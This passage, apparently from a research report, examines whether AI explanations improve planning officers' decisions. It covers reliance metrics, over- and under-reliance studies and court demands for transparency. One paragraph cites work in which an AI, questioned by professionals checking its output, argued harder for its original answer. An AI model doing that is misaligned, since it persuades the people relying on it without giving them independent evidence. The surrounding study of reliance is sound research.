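With 12 decisions per planner and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2. Each format then needs 356 × 3.2, or about 1,139 decisions, from 95 planners. A correlation of 0.2 seems reasonable because the variation in how many suggestions people accepted in the hospital results implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

An experiment comparing prediction-only, feature-attribution and counterfactual formats would therefore need 285 planners. If they all came from the fifteen English councils in the PlanAssist expansion, each council would have to provide an average of 19. Comparing each pair of formats would also require three tests, which increases the risk that one will look significant by chance. A standard correction raises the requirement to about 127 planners per format, or 381 in total.

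Giving each planner more cases only slightly reduces the number of planners needed. With 24 decisions each instead of 12, the number needed for one format falls from 95 to 84. It can't fall below 72 however many cases each planner judges, because with a correlation of 0.2 between one planner's decisions, even an unlimited number of them provides only as much information as five independent decisions.

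Researchers would need far fewer planners if they showed each one more than one format, as the hospital study did. Comparing each planner's decisions across formats largely cancels out any general tendency to accept or reject advice. If each planner made six decisions in each of two formats, about 48 planners in total could be enough, compared with 190 in separate groups. This assumes that the formats affect all planners similarly, and the number rises if they do not.

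The saving also depends on one format not affecting how planners respond to the next. After reading counterfactuals for six clinic sites, a planner may keep asking how close each new site is to the threshold, even when the screen shows only a score. The hospital researchers randomised the order of the formats, which stops this effect from consistently favouring one of them. But the effect can still make the formats' results look more alike than they would if each planner had used only one.

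## Does higher acceptance mean better decisions?

An experiment with enough planners might show that a new explanation format raises acceptance of AI recommendations by ten percentage points. The format would have improved the planners' decisions if most of the additional recommendations they accepted were right, and worsened them if most were wrong.

### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Planners rely on an AI appropriately when they accept its right recommendations and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Suppose an AI makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, and two groups of planners see them with different explanation formats:

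| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| All recommendations accepted (of 100) | 78 | 92 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 80 |

Rejecting a wrong recommendation again counts as a correct decision, so planners using format A make 82 correct decisions: they accept 70 correct recommendations and reject 12 wrong ones. Planners using format B accept 14 more recommendations, but 8 of those are wrong, so they make only 80 correct decisions. They would have made the same number by accepting every recommendation without reading it.

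Whether greater acceptance is likely to improve decisions depends on which recommendations planners reject. Under format A, they reject 10 correct recommendations and 12 wrong ones. If a more persuasive explanation led them to accept some of these 22 at random, they would on average make more new errors than they corrected.

These totals count both kinds of mistake equally. If accepting a wrong recommendation does half as much harm as rejecting a right one, the mistakes under A count as 14 (8 × ½ + 10) and those under B as 12 (16 × ½ + 4), so B becomes the better format.

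Researchers can measure reliance more precisely if they ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. A good explanation should raise the first rate without lowering the second.

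Neither figure can be calculated for someone whose first answer always matches the AI's, because both become zero divided by zero. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), a study of bird identification, gives such people a score of 50% on both. Planning officers who already agree with a tool about most house extensions could easily get this score, which would not measure how they treat bad advice.

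### How an explanation can persuade without informing

An explanation may persuade people simply because it looks like a justification. This could be why the hospital planners looked less at the shift plan when suggestions came with reasons. The trade site Digital Health Insights describes a diagnosis experiment with results consistent with this idea. When the AI was wrong, lay participants' accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also read an explanation written by a language model. When the AI was right, the written explanations raised accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone did. So the explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The results don't show whether participants did so because reasons were given or because they believed the reasons.

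Checking an explanation also takes effort. An officer can read "the extension would not overlook the neighbours" in a few seconds, but she needs the drawings, and perhaps a site visit, to check whether it is true. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice. Deciding first reduced over-reliance, which suggests people follow bad advice partly because they have not thought about the case. People also disliked having to do it, which would be a problem in an office that wanted its staff to use the tool willingly.

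Asking the system for more reasons is easier than visiting the site, but it may be a poor substitute. D3, a research institute at Harvard, cites work on professionals who tried to validate a model's output by questioning it. The AI could respond by arguing harder for its original answer. A planner would then get more persuasion without any independent evidence.

A third possibility is that explanations make people think they understand more than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Many people believe they know how a zip works until someone asks them to describe it step by step. Counterfactuals might produce a stronger illusion than feature attributions because they are short and intuitive. Knowing that a 16-minute journey would have ruled out Mill Road can feel like knowing how the model scores sites. This is still conjecture. In 2026, researchers proposed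 a laboratory experiment that would compare the two formats by measuring the gap between people's perceived and actual understanding of a system, but they have so far described only the plan. They expect experts to be less susceptible to the illusion.

### Wrong reasons for right advice

Most research on over-reliance concerns wrong recommendations. A right recommendation with a wrong explanation can also do harm, though the harm may not show up in the acceptance rate or even in the number of correct decisions. Suppose Mill Road is the best site for the clinic, but the written rationale wrongly includes the existing surgery among the factors the system considered. The planner accepts the right site, but she may then trust the system on the next site, where the existing surgery should decide the choice.

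In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues studied this neglected problem with 136 participants. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises experiments with deliberately wrong explanations. When people classified birds with an AI's help, such explanations lowered their accuracy, particularly among non-experts. When people classified buildings by architectural style, wrong written explanations lowered their accuracy both while they worked with the AI and afterwards, when they worked alone.

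*Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study with 160 participants, calls the harm from wrong explanations of correct advice a "misinformation effect". For an office that uses AI to help train junior planners, the most worrying part is the mistakes participants made later, without the AI. They no longer had its advice to follow too closely, so they must have learned something from the explanations, such as a wrong idea of which features matter.

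*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cautions that these experiments measured how well people did the task, not how well they understood the model. Some of the damage to performance during the collaboration could have come from lost trust, since someone who notices an absurd explanation may reject the correct advice that came with it (under-reliance).

### Biased advice with a plausible reason

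In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) tested what happens when an explanation hides the actual reason for a recommendation. Online participants played hiring managers and chose one candidate from each of 60 pairs. They saw a photograph of each candidate and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education. They judged the first 20 pairs alone, the next 20 with an AI's recommendation, and the last 20 alone again.

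Of the 20 pairs with advice, 14 consisted of a man and a woman. The AI recommended the man in all 14 for half of the groups, and the woman in all 14 for the other half. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a counterfactual, for example that the system would have recommended candidate B if B's education score had been higher.

These counterfactuals were false. The "AI" was a simple rule that picked a candidate by gender, then cited a score on which the other candidate was weaker as the reason. Raising B's education score and running the system again would not have changed the recommendation, but participants could not test this, and each explanation looked reasonable on its own.

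Participants followed the advice about 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified, and counterfactuals made no significant difference (p = 0.123). Only 8 of the 294 people in the analysis reported noticing a systematic bias. A system that ignored gender would favour the same gender in all 14 mixed pairs only about once in 8,000 attempts, so participants had evidence of the bias. The count may be somewhat too low, since participants reported what they had noticed in an optional comment and about a third offered no observation. But it seems unlikely that many of them noticed the pattern and didn't mention it.

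The counterfactuals did seem to affect people's later choices. Kuhl and Bush compared participants' unaided choices before and after the advice, using only pairs of candidates with the same total score, which left 130 people in groups of 31 to 37. Participants who had seen recommendations alone shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had also seen counterfactuals shifted the other way (p = 0.003 for the difference in pattern).

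Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked a reaction against the AI's preferences, perhaps without people being aware of it. The experiment did not test this idea, and its groups were small, so the result needs repeating. The reversal is also not clearly an improvement, because preferring women to equally qualified men is no fairer than preferring men. Measuring acceptance during the advice phase would not have revealed either shift.

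A planning officer would find this kind of bias even harder to see. She handles one application at a time, often weeks apart, and each draft gives reasons for that case only. If a model treated loft conversions in one neighbourhood more harshly, every refusal might cite a real weakness in the drawings. To find the pattern, someone would have to compare many cases, including those other officers had decided.

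### Counterfactuals that slow people down

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee, 2023) summarises an earlier experiment by Lee and Chong Jun Chew, which found a more direct benefit from counterfactuals. Seven therapists and ten lay people used an AI to help them assess how well stroke survivors moved. Each participant used both feature importance scores, which showed how much measurements such as joint angles had contributed to the AI's assessment, and counterfactuals, which showed how a patient's movement would have to change for the AI to classify it as normal.

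Counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong AI outputs by 21% compared with feature importance. Lee and Chew had expected counterfactuals to encourage analytical thinking, because a person has to imagine the altered movement and ask whether it makes sense. With either explanation, participants still did worse with wrong advice than they did alone. Therapists relied on wrong outputs less than lay people did, so experiments with lay people may overstate how easily an AI would mislead experts in their own field. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fool Me Once?* that researchers seldom test explanation methods on their intended users, so few experiments can show whether this is the case.

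Both therapists and lay people rated feature importance as more useful and more trustworthy, and said it took less effort. A hospital choosing a format by staff preference would have picked the one that led to more over-reliance. The study had only 17 participants, so the 21% figure is an early indication. It also had no group that saw the AI's output without an explanation, so it can't show whether counterfactuals reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation or merely increased it less than feature importance did.

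### Explanations that teach

Over many cases, an explanation can also affect how well planners decide without the system. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with contrastive explanations, which compare the recommended option with another that the user was likely to choose. For example, a planner might favour Station Yard for the clinic when the system recommends Mill Road. An ordinary explanation would cite Mill Road's density and short journeys. A contrastive one would state only that patients would reach Mill Road eight minutes sooner, leaving out density because it is the same at both sites. Contrastive explanations differ from counterfactuals in comparing two real options instead of altering one of them.

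The researchers asked 628 American online workers to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. Participants judged 5 cases alone, then 14 with an AI, then 5 more alone, while a control group had no AI at any stage. The researchers trained a second model on lay people's choices to predict the likely alternative to the AI's recommendation. For a woman who wants strength and flexibility, the display might show that many people would choose resistance training, then explain that pilates serves both aims.

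After adjustment for starting performance, people who had seen these contrastive explanations chose correctly in 47% of the final cases, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary one-sided explanations and 32% for those who had never had an AI. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was significant (p = 0.02), but the difference between one-sided explanations and no AI was not. People's sense of their own competence was unrelated to how much they had learned, so a survey of users would not have identified the better format.

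Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Asking them for their own choice first did not help either, though it had in earlier research. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation that addresses a person's own answer is more persuasive, which may cancel the benefit of thinking through the decision first.

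The experiment's design also made it hard for contrastive explanations to expose the AI's mistakes. Whenever the AI's recommendation was wrong, the alternative shown beside it was wrong too, and usually worse. A planner comparing a poor site with a worse one will reasonably choose the poor one. The result might be different if the alternative were sometimes correct, as a planner's own preference often would be.

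### When an explanation should lower acceptance

Some explanations are useful because they lead people to reject the advice. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender, using an AI's predictions of who would default on real loans of $10,000 each. According to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2,512 people took part online, and the applicants were unemployed and needed money for living expenses.

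When explanations revealed that the AI had penalised applicants for being non-White or female, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. Overriding it was a mistake if the aim was to maximise the lender's profit, but it was what a conscientious loan officer ought to do to treat applicants equally. A supplier who saw acceptance fall after adding these explanations might conclude that the explanations had failed.

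In *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) randomly assigned some participants bonuses that depended on whether borrowers repaid. These participants asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations appeared to be purely financial or when the applicants' demographics were hidden. They were therefore probably not just saving time, since a financial explanation also takes time to read. Chan interprets the pattern as wilful ignorance, in which people avoid a fact that would make a profitable decision uncomfortable.

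Some systems show an explanation only when the user presses a button. A planning officer with a target for closing cases has some reason not to press it, since an explanation that raises doubts about the recommendation means more work. Acceptance would stay high among officers who never read the explanations, and the office could still truthfully say that its tool provides them.

In a secondary experiment, Chan found that people undervalued explanations even when combining them with private knowledge would have improved their accuracy. They failed to think through how they would use each thing an explanation might reveal. Suppose a planner knows that the road to the Mill Road site floods every winter. She should mark the site down if the explanation shows that the model used only density and average journey time, but not if it shows that the model already counted flooding, because she would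 be counting it twice. The explanation is useful because she can combine it with what she knows about the road, but she has to anticipate this before she will ask for it.

Overriding an AI more often does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which people read short biographies and decided whether to override an AI's guess that someone was a teacher or a professor. The AI made the same guesses in both versions of the experiment, but some explanations highlighted relevant words such as "research", while others highlighted gendered words such as "she". Objecting to the highlighted words was therefore no reason to think a particular guess was wrong, and the explanations did not help people tell right guesses from wrong ones.

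### When people should accept more

Rejecting good advice also harms people, such as patients who travel further because a planner trusted her instinct over a sound forecast. Suppose another group of planners sees the 100 recommendations and accepts only 50 of the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. They make 60 correct decisions, whereas accepting every recommendation would give 80. Three-quarters of the recommendations they reject are right, so a format that led them to accept even a random selection of these would improve their decisions.

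In the exercise experiment, the AI was right in 10 of the 14 cases (71%), but people who saw its advice chose correctly only 56% of the time on average. The published averages imply that they followed the advice in about 73% of the cases where it was right. Most of the recommendations they rejected were therefore good. Rejecting a bad one seldom helped, because they still had to find the right exercise among the other six, and they managed this in only 14% of the cases where the AI was wrong. An explanation that led people to accept more of the advice, right or wrong, would have improved their immediate results, though they might have learned less.

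Under-reliance and over-reliance can also require different explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports experiments in which the system changed its explanations according to how much users said they trusted it. Showing reasons for the advice when trust was low reduced under-reliance and improved final decisions. Showing reasons against the advice when trust was 8 or more out of 10 reduced over-reliance and improved decisions in almost all settings. If this worked for planners, the best format would depend on how much the planner trusted the system at the time. An office that did this would have to be open about it, since officers might resent being shown different arguments depending on their trust in the system.

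Evidence from working loan officers suggests that accepting AI recommendations too readily and resisting them too readily can both lead to worse decisions. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026), which analyses a small-business lender's records, finds that officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they collected and used "soft" information, which does not fit easily into a database. They added less when they were mentally tired or prone to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice because it comes from an algorithm.

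The same distinction makes sense in planning. An officer who overrules a draft because she has seen the neighbour's kitchen is using information the system lacks. If she overrules it because she dislikes computers or is tired, she probably makes the decision worse. Both decisions lower the acceptance rate by the same amount.

### Decisions without a known right answer

Like checks of calibration, all of these calculations require knowing which answers were right. In the exercise experiment, the correct answers came from a model trained on one specialist's judgements, which is reasonable for choosing between pilates and boxing. If researchers scored planning decisions against one senior planner's opinion, "over-reliance" would partly mean agreeing with the AI when that planner disagreed with it.

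Two experienced planners can disagree about an application without either making a mistake. One may think six new homes justify losing a row of mature trees, while the other may not. They can agree on the number of homes and the condition of the trees but still disagree because they weigh homes and trees differently. A more accurate model could improve the facts they use, but it could not determine how much value they should place on the trees.

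Even when later events could show whether a decision was right, planners see only the results of the option they chose. A health authority, for example, can count patients only at the clinics it builds. Lenders have a milder version of this problem, since they see who repays only among the people they lend to. Planning decisions also take longer to show results. By the time a new estate has changed the traffic, a school may have closed and a bus route moved, which makes the estate's effect hard to isolate.

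Councils have thousands of past decisions, but these are an unreliable substitute because they can include the council's mistakes. Suppose a council trains an AI on some of its old decisions and scores its officers against others. An officer who accepted every recommendation would look accurate wherever the AI had learned the council's habits, including the bad ones. If the council had been too strict about dormer windows for twenty years, an officer who overruled the AI to allow one would be marked wrong.

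Researchers can still score the parts of a recommendation that have a definite answer. A draft may cite a policy that the council has withdrawn, misread the height of a wall, or place a site outside a flood zone when it lies inside. Researchers could plant such errors in some drafts and count how many of them officers catch under each format. If a format raised acceptance of sound drafts and officers still caught just as many planted errors, that would be good evidence that it improves decisions. The test would not cover whether six homes are worth losing the trees. For that question, researchers could at most ask several planners independently and report how far they agreed.

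## Do the findings carry over to officials making public decisions?

Most participants in experiments on AI explanations judge invented cases for a small payment and are not held responsible for the result, while public officials answer to managers, politicians and the people affected by their decisions. Three earlier studies, published between 2020 and 2023, looked at public decisions, but only the latest gave serving officials the same kind of advice with and without an explanation.

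### Police officers and predicted escape routes

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers on a mock version of a tool that the national police were developing. In an online survey in May and June 2021, the officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. After each one, they chose between two places to cut off the suspects' escape, one of which the tool recommended. Some officers did not finish all three scenarios, so the study collected 294 decisions.

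The researchers had asked other officers beforehand which place fitted their professional judgement. They then randomly varied whether the tool recommended that place or the other one, and whether it gave a one-sentence written reason. For the robbery, it might recommend the place near the motorway because robbers often escape that way, or the other place because it would stop them reaching the next town. The experiment did not test feature attributions or counterfactuals.

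The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7, with these averages:

| | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matched professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted matching advice significantly more (p = 0.003). Giving a reason raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points (95% interval −0.13 to 0.40), which was not significant. In the table, reasons seem to have helped only when the advice was unwelcome, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.42).

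The evidence on acceptance is less direct. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers "trust and follow" advice that agrees with their judgement. They found that the odds of an officer following a recommendation rose by about 28% with each extra point of trust. But they do not report how often officers followed matching and conflicting advice, or advice with and without reasons.

The study's published regression implies that officers followed about 170 of the 294 recommendations (58%). Even if they followed all 132 that matched professional judgement, they must also have followed at least about 38 of the 162 that went against it, or nearly a quarter. The conflict was fairly mild. Officers rated how well the advice agreed with their own judgement, and the published statistics suggest that the conflicting recommendations averaged about 4.2 out of 7, which is close to neutral. A planner who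 has seen a site under water may disagree much more strongly with a model that recommends building there.

The researchers also had some officers choose a place without any AI advice, but left these answers out of the analysis because they weren't relevant to the hypotheses. Comparing them with the other answers would show how much the recommendations changed officers' choices. The study's data are public, so someone could probably make this comparison and calculate how often officers accepted recommendations given with and without reasons.

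### Advice that fits a stereotype

Selten and colleagues compare their result with work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who looked for automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer despite evidence that it is wrong. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the human expert.

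A second experiment found what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The two researchers later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants and this time did not find selective adherence. The study took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of an algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the same officials might have behaved differently a few years earlier, and results from one public body may not hold in another that has had no such scandal.

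These experiments did not compare explanation formats, but they show how agreement between an official and an AI can mislead. If a model has learned to repeat mistakes in a council's past decisions, officers who tend to make the same mistakes may find its reasons convincing. Acceptance would then be high because the officers and the model were wrong in the same way.

### Visible rules in immigration cases

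In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how an algorithm works. Participants granted or refused 30 asylum or residence applications modelled on the work of the Dutch immigration service. They decided without an algorithm, with "business rules", or with machine learning. Business rules are legal conditions written as explicit instructions, and participants could read the ones behind each suggestion. The machine-learning system showed only a suggestion and its level of certainty.

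Participants made an average of 23.2 correct decisions without an algorithm, 24.7 with machine learning and 25.8 with business rules. If we treat the results as coming from separate groups, the published variances give a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.2 more correct decisions with rules than with machine learning. Visible rules therefore seem to have helped, though possibly by very little.

These figures can't be converted into acceptance rates. The researchers made half of the suggestions wrong, so a participant who followed all of them would have made 15 correct decisions. With business rules, participants made about 4.2 mistakes. If every mistake came from accepting a wrong suggestion, they accepted 64% of the suggestions, but if every mistake came from rejecting a right one, they accepted 36%. The visible rules could therefore have raised acceptance, lowered it or left it unchanged.

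Surprisingly, the suggestions helped even though they were right only half the time, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two options. The business rules may have helped on their own, by reminding participants what the law required. A planning officer might similarly use a tool's list of policies as a checklist while ignoring its recommendation. The explanation would then improve her decision without making her more likely to accept the advice.

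The participants were mostly master's students on courses that prepare people for government work, because the researchers could not recruit enough officials. A few civil servants also took part, and their results looked similar, but there were too few of them for a statistical comparison. People classed as experienced made about three more correct decisions than the others. However, this group included international students who had applied for a Dutch visa themselves, which is useful experience but quite different from deciding applications as an official.

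### A mapping tool in a working city administration

Officials can accept or reject a recommendation only if their office can get the system to work. In *Responsible AI for Cities*, Tonnarelli and Mora studied a case where getting it to work was the main difficulty. The South African municipality of eThekwini, which includes Durban, has about 314,000 households in 580 informal settlements. Staff had been marking the buildings by hand on aerial photographs, and a United Nations technology unit in Hamburg developed a tool, BEAM, to find them automatically. BEAM identifies buildings but does not recommend what to do about them, so the study reports no acceptance rate. The study is based on interviews with 13 managers and technical staff from the city and the UN unit while the tool was still being tested.

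The data caused trouble early on. The city's internet connection was so slow that someone had to take about 200 gigabytes of photographs to Germany on a hard drive. The model reached 94% accuracy on images from 2019 but did much worse on those from 2020, because the weather, season and camera had changed, so the developers had to retrain it. An explanation of how BEAM recognised a roof in the 2019 images would have been little help to someone mapping the city a year later.

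The task also changed, which affected whether the output was acceptable. The unit responsible for informal settlements handed the project to the city's central mapping department, which had more technical expertise but wanted a map of every building. BEAM was trained on small informal dwellings and performed poorly on factories and large houses. Its outlines were also too rough for planning services to individual households, although staff thought they were good enough for a quick overall estimate.

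A lack of skills and equipment also limited use. Staff liked the simple screen for analysing images, but they needed programming skills to retrain the model. The municipality did not own a computer powerful enough to run BEAM and had to buy one. The developers estimated that processing the whole city would take about 72 hours, but one interviewee expected it to take three or four weeks because of office hours, power cuts and a slow network.

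Tonnarelli and Mora found that people cared less about how the algorithm worked than about its confidence and the quality of its results. This priority is reasonable for a tool that finds buildings, since anyone can compare its output with the photograph. It may not hold for a system that recommends which settlement should get drains first, because that recommendation can't be checked against a photograph.

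### What changes in a planning office

Telling participants that they are officials does not recreate the conditions officials work under. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes the City Manager Game, an online exercise for a university course in which 69 people acted as city managers. They made forecasts, such as the number of applications to a grant programme, then saw advice presented as coming from an AI or a human expert and could revise their answers. They scored points for accuracy against predetermined outcomes, and for most of the game they learned the outcome after each round. They did not have to persuade a committee or answer to residents, so the game mainly shows how people use advice when forecasting. It did not test explanation formats.

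Such a game leaves out personal accountability, among other things, and accountability could raise or lower acceptance. An officer may follow the system because "the computer recommended it" seems a safe defence if something goes wrong. She may also reject advice she would have accepted in a game, because she has to defend the decision herself. Her employer's expectations probably matter a great deal. Selten and colleagues cite case studies of similar predictive policing systems, in which Dutch officers treated theirs as a "helping hand" while German officers could less easily depart from the recommendations. If an office makes it hard to overrule a system, acceptance will be high whatever explanation appears on the screen. The police experiment did not vary how accountable officers were for their choices.

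Contested goals are likely to lower acceptance, and they can also reverse the effect of an explanation. Suppose a tool gives new homes priority over mature trees, and its explanation makes this obvious. In this invented example, the explanation raises acceptance from 80% to 85% among officers who share that priority, but lowers it from 60% to 50% among those who don't. Average acceptance then rises from 76% to 78% in a council where four-fifths of officers share the priority, and falls from 70% to 67.5% where only half do. The same format could therefore raise acceptance in one town and lower it in another. The immigration experiment can't show whether this happens, because Janssen and colleagues used only cases in which nobody disputed the correct decision.

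Planners also wait years to learn whether a decision was right, if they ever do. Without that feedback, they may keep distrusting a good system or trusting a bad one. Explanations might have more influence because planners have no track record to judge the system by. Participants in the immigration experiment received no feedback and still rejected many wrong suggestions, but they worked for 75 minutes at most. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have used highly reliable systems for a long time. The officers in their study were new to the tool, so acceptance could rise after months of use without problems.

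In many offices, a senior colleague checks the officer's report. The officer may accept more AI drafts because she expects someone else to catch the mistakes, or fewer because she expects awkward questions. Janssen and colleagues tested people individually, but they recommend involving more than one person because no participant detected every mistake. If two reviewers each caught 60% of wrong drafts independently, together they would catch 84%. But if both read the same persuasive rationale and missed the same errors, the second would add nothing. An explanation that misleads one person could do more damage in an office than the results for individuals suggest.

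Councillors can then overrule the officer, although in England they no longer decide most small applications. Suppose an explanation raises officers' acceptance of the AI's recommendations to grant or refuse permission from 80% to 90%, and councillors overturn 10% of officers' recommendations regardless of what the AI recommended. The share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation then rises from 74% to 82%, an increase of eight percentage points instead of ten. These shares include cases where councillors overturned an officer who had rejected the AI's advice. Officers may also take into account what they expect councillors to decide. For example, an officer who expects them to refuse a hostel may recommend refusal even though she found the AI's case for granting permission persuasive. None of the three studies of public decisions included a politician who could reverse the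 result.

The last difference is local knowledge. Officers in the police experiment trusted advice more when it matched what they knew, but they were applying general knowledge, such as the fact that robbers like motorways, to a simplified map. A planner may know something about the place that the model lacks, such as the winter flooding on the way to the Mill Road site. That should make her more willing to reject the advice, especially if an explanation confirms that the model did not include it. The house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which people lacked facts about a house and usually left the estimate to the AI, whichever explanation format they had seen.

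### Direction and size

An effect found in an experiment may have the same direction in a planning office but a different size. A council can choose which format to try first from the direction alone, but it needs to know the size to decide whether a better explanation is worth paying for.

Planners probably also tend to trust advice that matches their own view, since two very different groups leaned this way. The tendency appeared among serving police officers, who, like planners, form judgements from training and experience. The Korean pension savers behaved similarly, moving less towards the recommendation if they wrongly believed that their own portfolio was better.

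Whether reasons raise acceptance among officials is much less certain. Neutral written explanations raised acceptance slightly among online participants. Among police officers, the estimated effect on trust was positive, but the true effect could easily be zero. Hospital ward managers and nurses accepted almost the same number of suggestions with and without reasons. A short rationale is therefore unlikely to make sceptical officials enthusiastic, but its effect could be slightly positive, zero or slightly negative. These studies tested reasons of a sentence or less. A language model's full draft report might have more influence, since an official can adopt its wording as well as its conclusion.

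The benefit of visible rules may carry over to decisions that rules mostly settle, such as whether a rear extension is too deep. It is less likely to extend to judgments such as whether a tower would spoil a view. The studies of officials included neither feature attributions nor counterfactuals in their comparisons, so they give no basis for choosing between the two.

Sizes are harder to transfer because they depend on the mix of cases. If researchers know the effect for each type of case, they can estimate the average effect in an office:

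effect in the office = Σ (share of cases of type k in the office × effect for type k)

The average effect of giving a reason depends on how often the advice goes against professional judgement. In the police experiment, a reason raised average trust by 0.25 points when the advice went against professional judgement and lowered it by 0.01 points when the advice matched. There, 55% of the recommendations went against it, so the average effect was 0.55 × 0.25 − 0.45 × 0.01, or about 0.13 points. A tool for routine house extensions might disagree with planning officers in only 15% of cases. The average effect would then be 0.15 × 0.25 − 0.85 × 0.01, or about 0.03 points, less than a quarter of the effect in the experiment.

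This calculation assumes that planners would respond to each type of case as police officers did, and that the difference between the two types is real, though it could be due to chance. It also corrects only for the mix of cases. Researchers can't correct for accountability or political override in the same way, because the police experiment varied neither and so didn't measure their effects.

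## Does an explanation that satisfies the planner satisfy the public and the courts?

A planner who accepts an AI recommendation still has to justify the decision to other people. Suppose an officer opposes a rear extension. The applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, and the neighbour wants to know whether anyone considered her loss of light. If the case goes to committee, councillors need to see which policies count for and against the extension. A judge would ask whether the council understood those policies and had lawful grounds. An explanation that is enough for the officer may not be enough for these people, because she also has the drawings, her training and perhaps a memory of the site, while they may have only what the council publishes.

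### The Dutch nitrogen software

Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government* describes AERIUS, software that Dutch authorities used to decide whether activities that add nitrogen to protected nature needed a permit. It was part of a national programme that began in July 2015. Nitrogen from livestock, traffic and industry settles on bogs and heaths, and 118 of the country's 162 Natura 2000 areas (nature sites protected under EU law) already had too much. The programme forecast a fall in nitrogen and let new projects use up part of that fall.

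A conservation group challenged permits for six livestock farms whose nitrogen reached two peat bogs. The Dutch Council of State (Raad van State), the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on the case in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017). The judges accepted that partly automated decisions were efficient and that a six-year programme had to rely on assumptions. But they warned that objectors might face a "black box" and would be at a disadvantage in court if they couldn't check how the authorities had reached a decision.

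The Raad van State therefore required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the system in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. Objectors had to be able to examine the material, or have an expert examine it, and dispute it with arguments. Judges also needed the material to test whether a decision was lawful.

The court then found gaps in the published material. Under the programme, nitrogen deposition was forecast to fall by 385 moles per hectare per year between 2012 and 2030, with about four-fifths of that fall coming from existing policies and cleaner technology. But the concentration of ammonia in the air had stopped falling in 2000, although calculated emissions had kept going down. The provincial government said the forecast accounted for this, but the documents did not show how.

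The programme also assumed economic growth of 2.5% a year, which it described as cautious, with a buffer for disappointing results. It did not state the expected growth rate. If that was 1.7%, the buffer was 0.8 percentage points, but if it was 2.4%, there was hardly any buffer. The court upheld both complaints but left the permits undecided, because it first had to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the programme was compatible with European nature law.

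A feature attribution or a counterfactual would not have filled these gaps. An attribution could have shown how much of a farm's nitrogen came from its cows and how much from its pigs. A counterfactual could have shown the farmer how many fewer cows would bring the farm below the level that required a permit. Both would have relied on the national forecast, which was what the conservation group disputed. An uncertainty range around each farm's result would have helped only if it included the uncertainty in the forecast. A written rationale could have described the assumptions, but only if its author had access to them.

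Similarly, a resident who disputes the choice of Mill Road for the clinic might need to know how old the travel survey is and why the model recommends sites that score above 70. An explanation of Mill Road's 78 points covers neither. She needs an account of the whole system, which the authority can write once and publish for everyone.

The ruling concerned a tool that Dutch authorities had to use, and it imposed the duty "in this case". A court might require less when a tool is optional, particularly if the officer had checked the facts herself. But before a council buys software, it would be wise to ask the supplier which assumptions it may publish.

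### Reasons for permission in Dover

The English case shows what a council's reasons must contain, although it did not involve software. A developer wanted to build 521 homes and a retirement village in a protected landscape near Dover. In a report of about 135 pages, the council's planning officers recommended permission for only 365 homes, leaving out the part of the site where building would do most harm. The council's economic advisers thought the smaller scheme would still be viable, but the developer's consultants said it would reduce the value of the land from £5.85 million to minus £3.03 million. Councillors approved all 521 homes.

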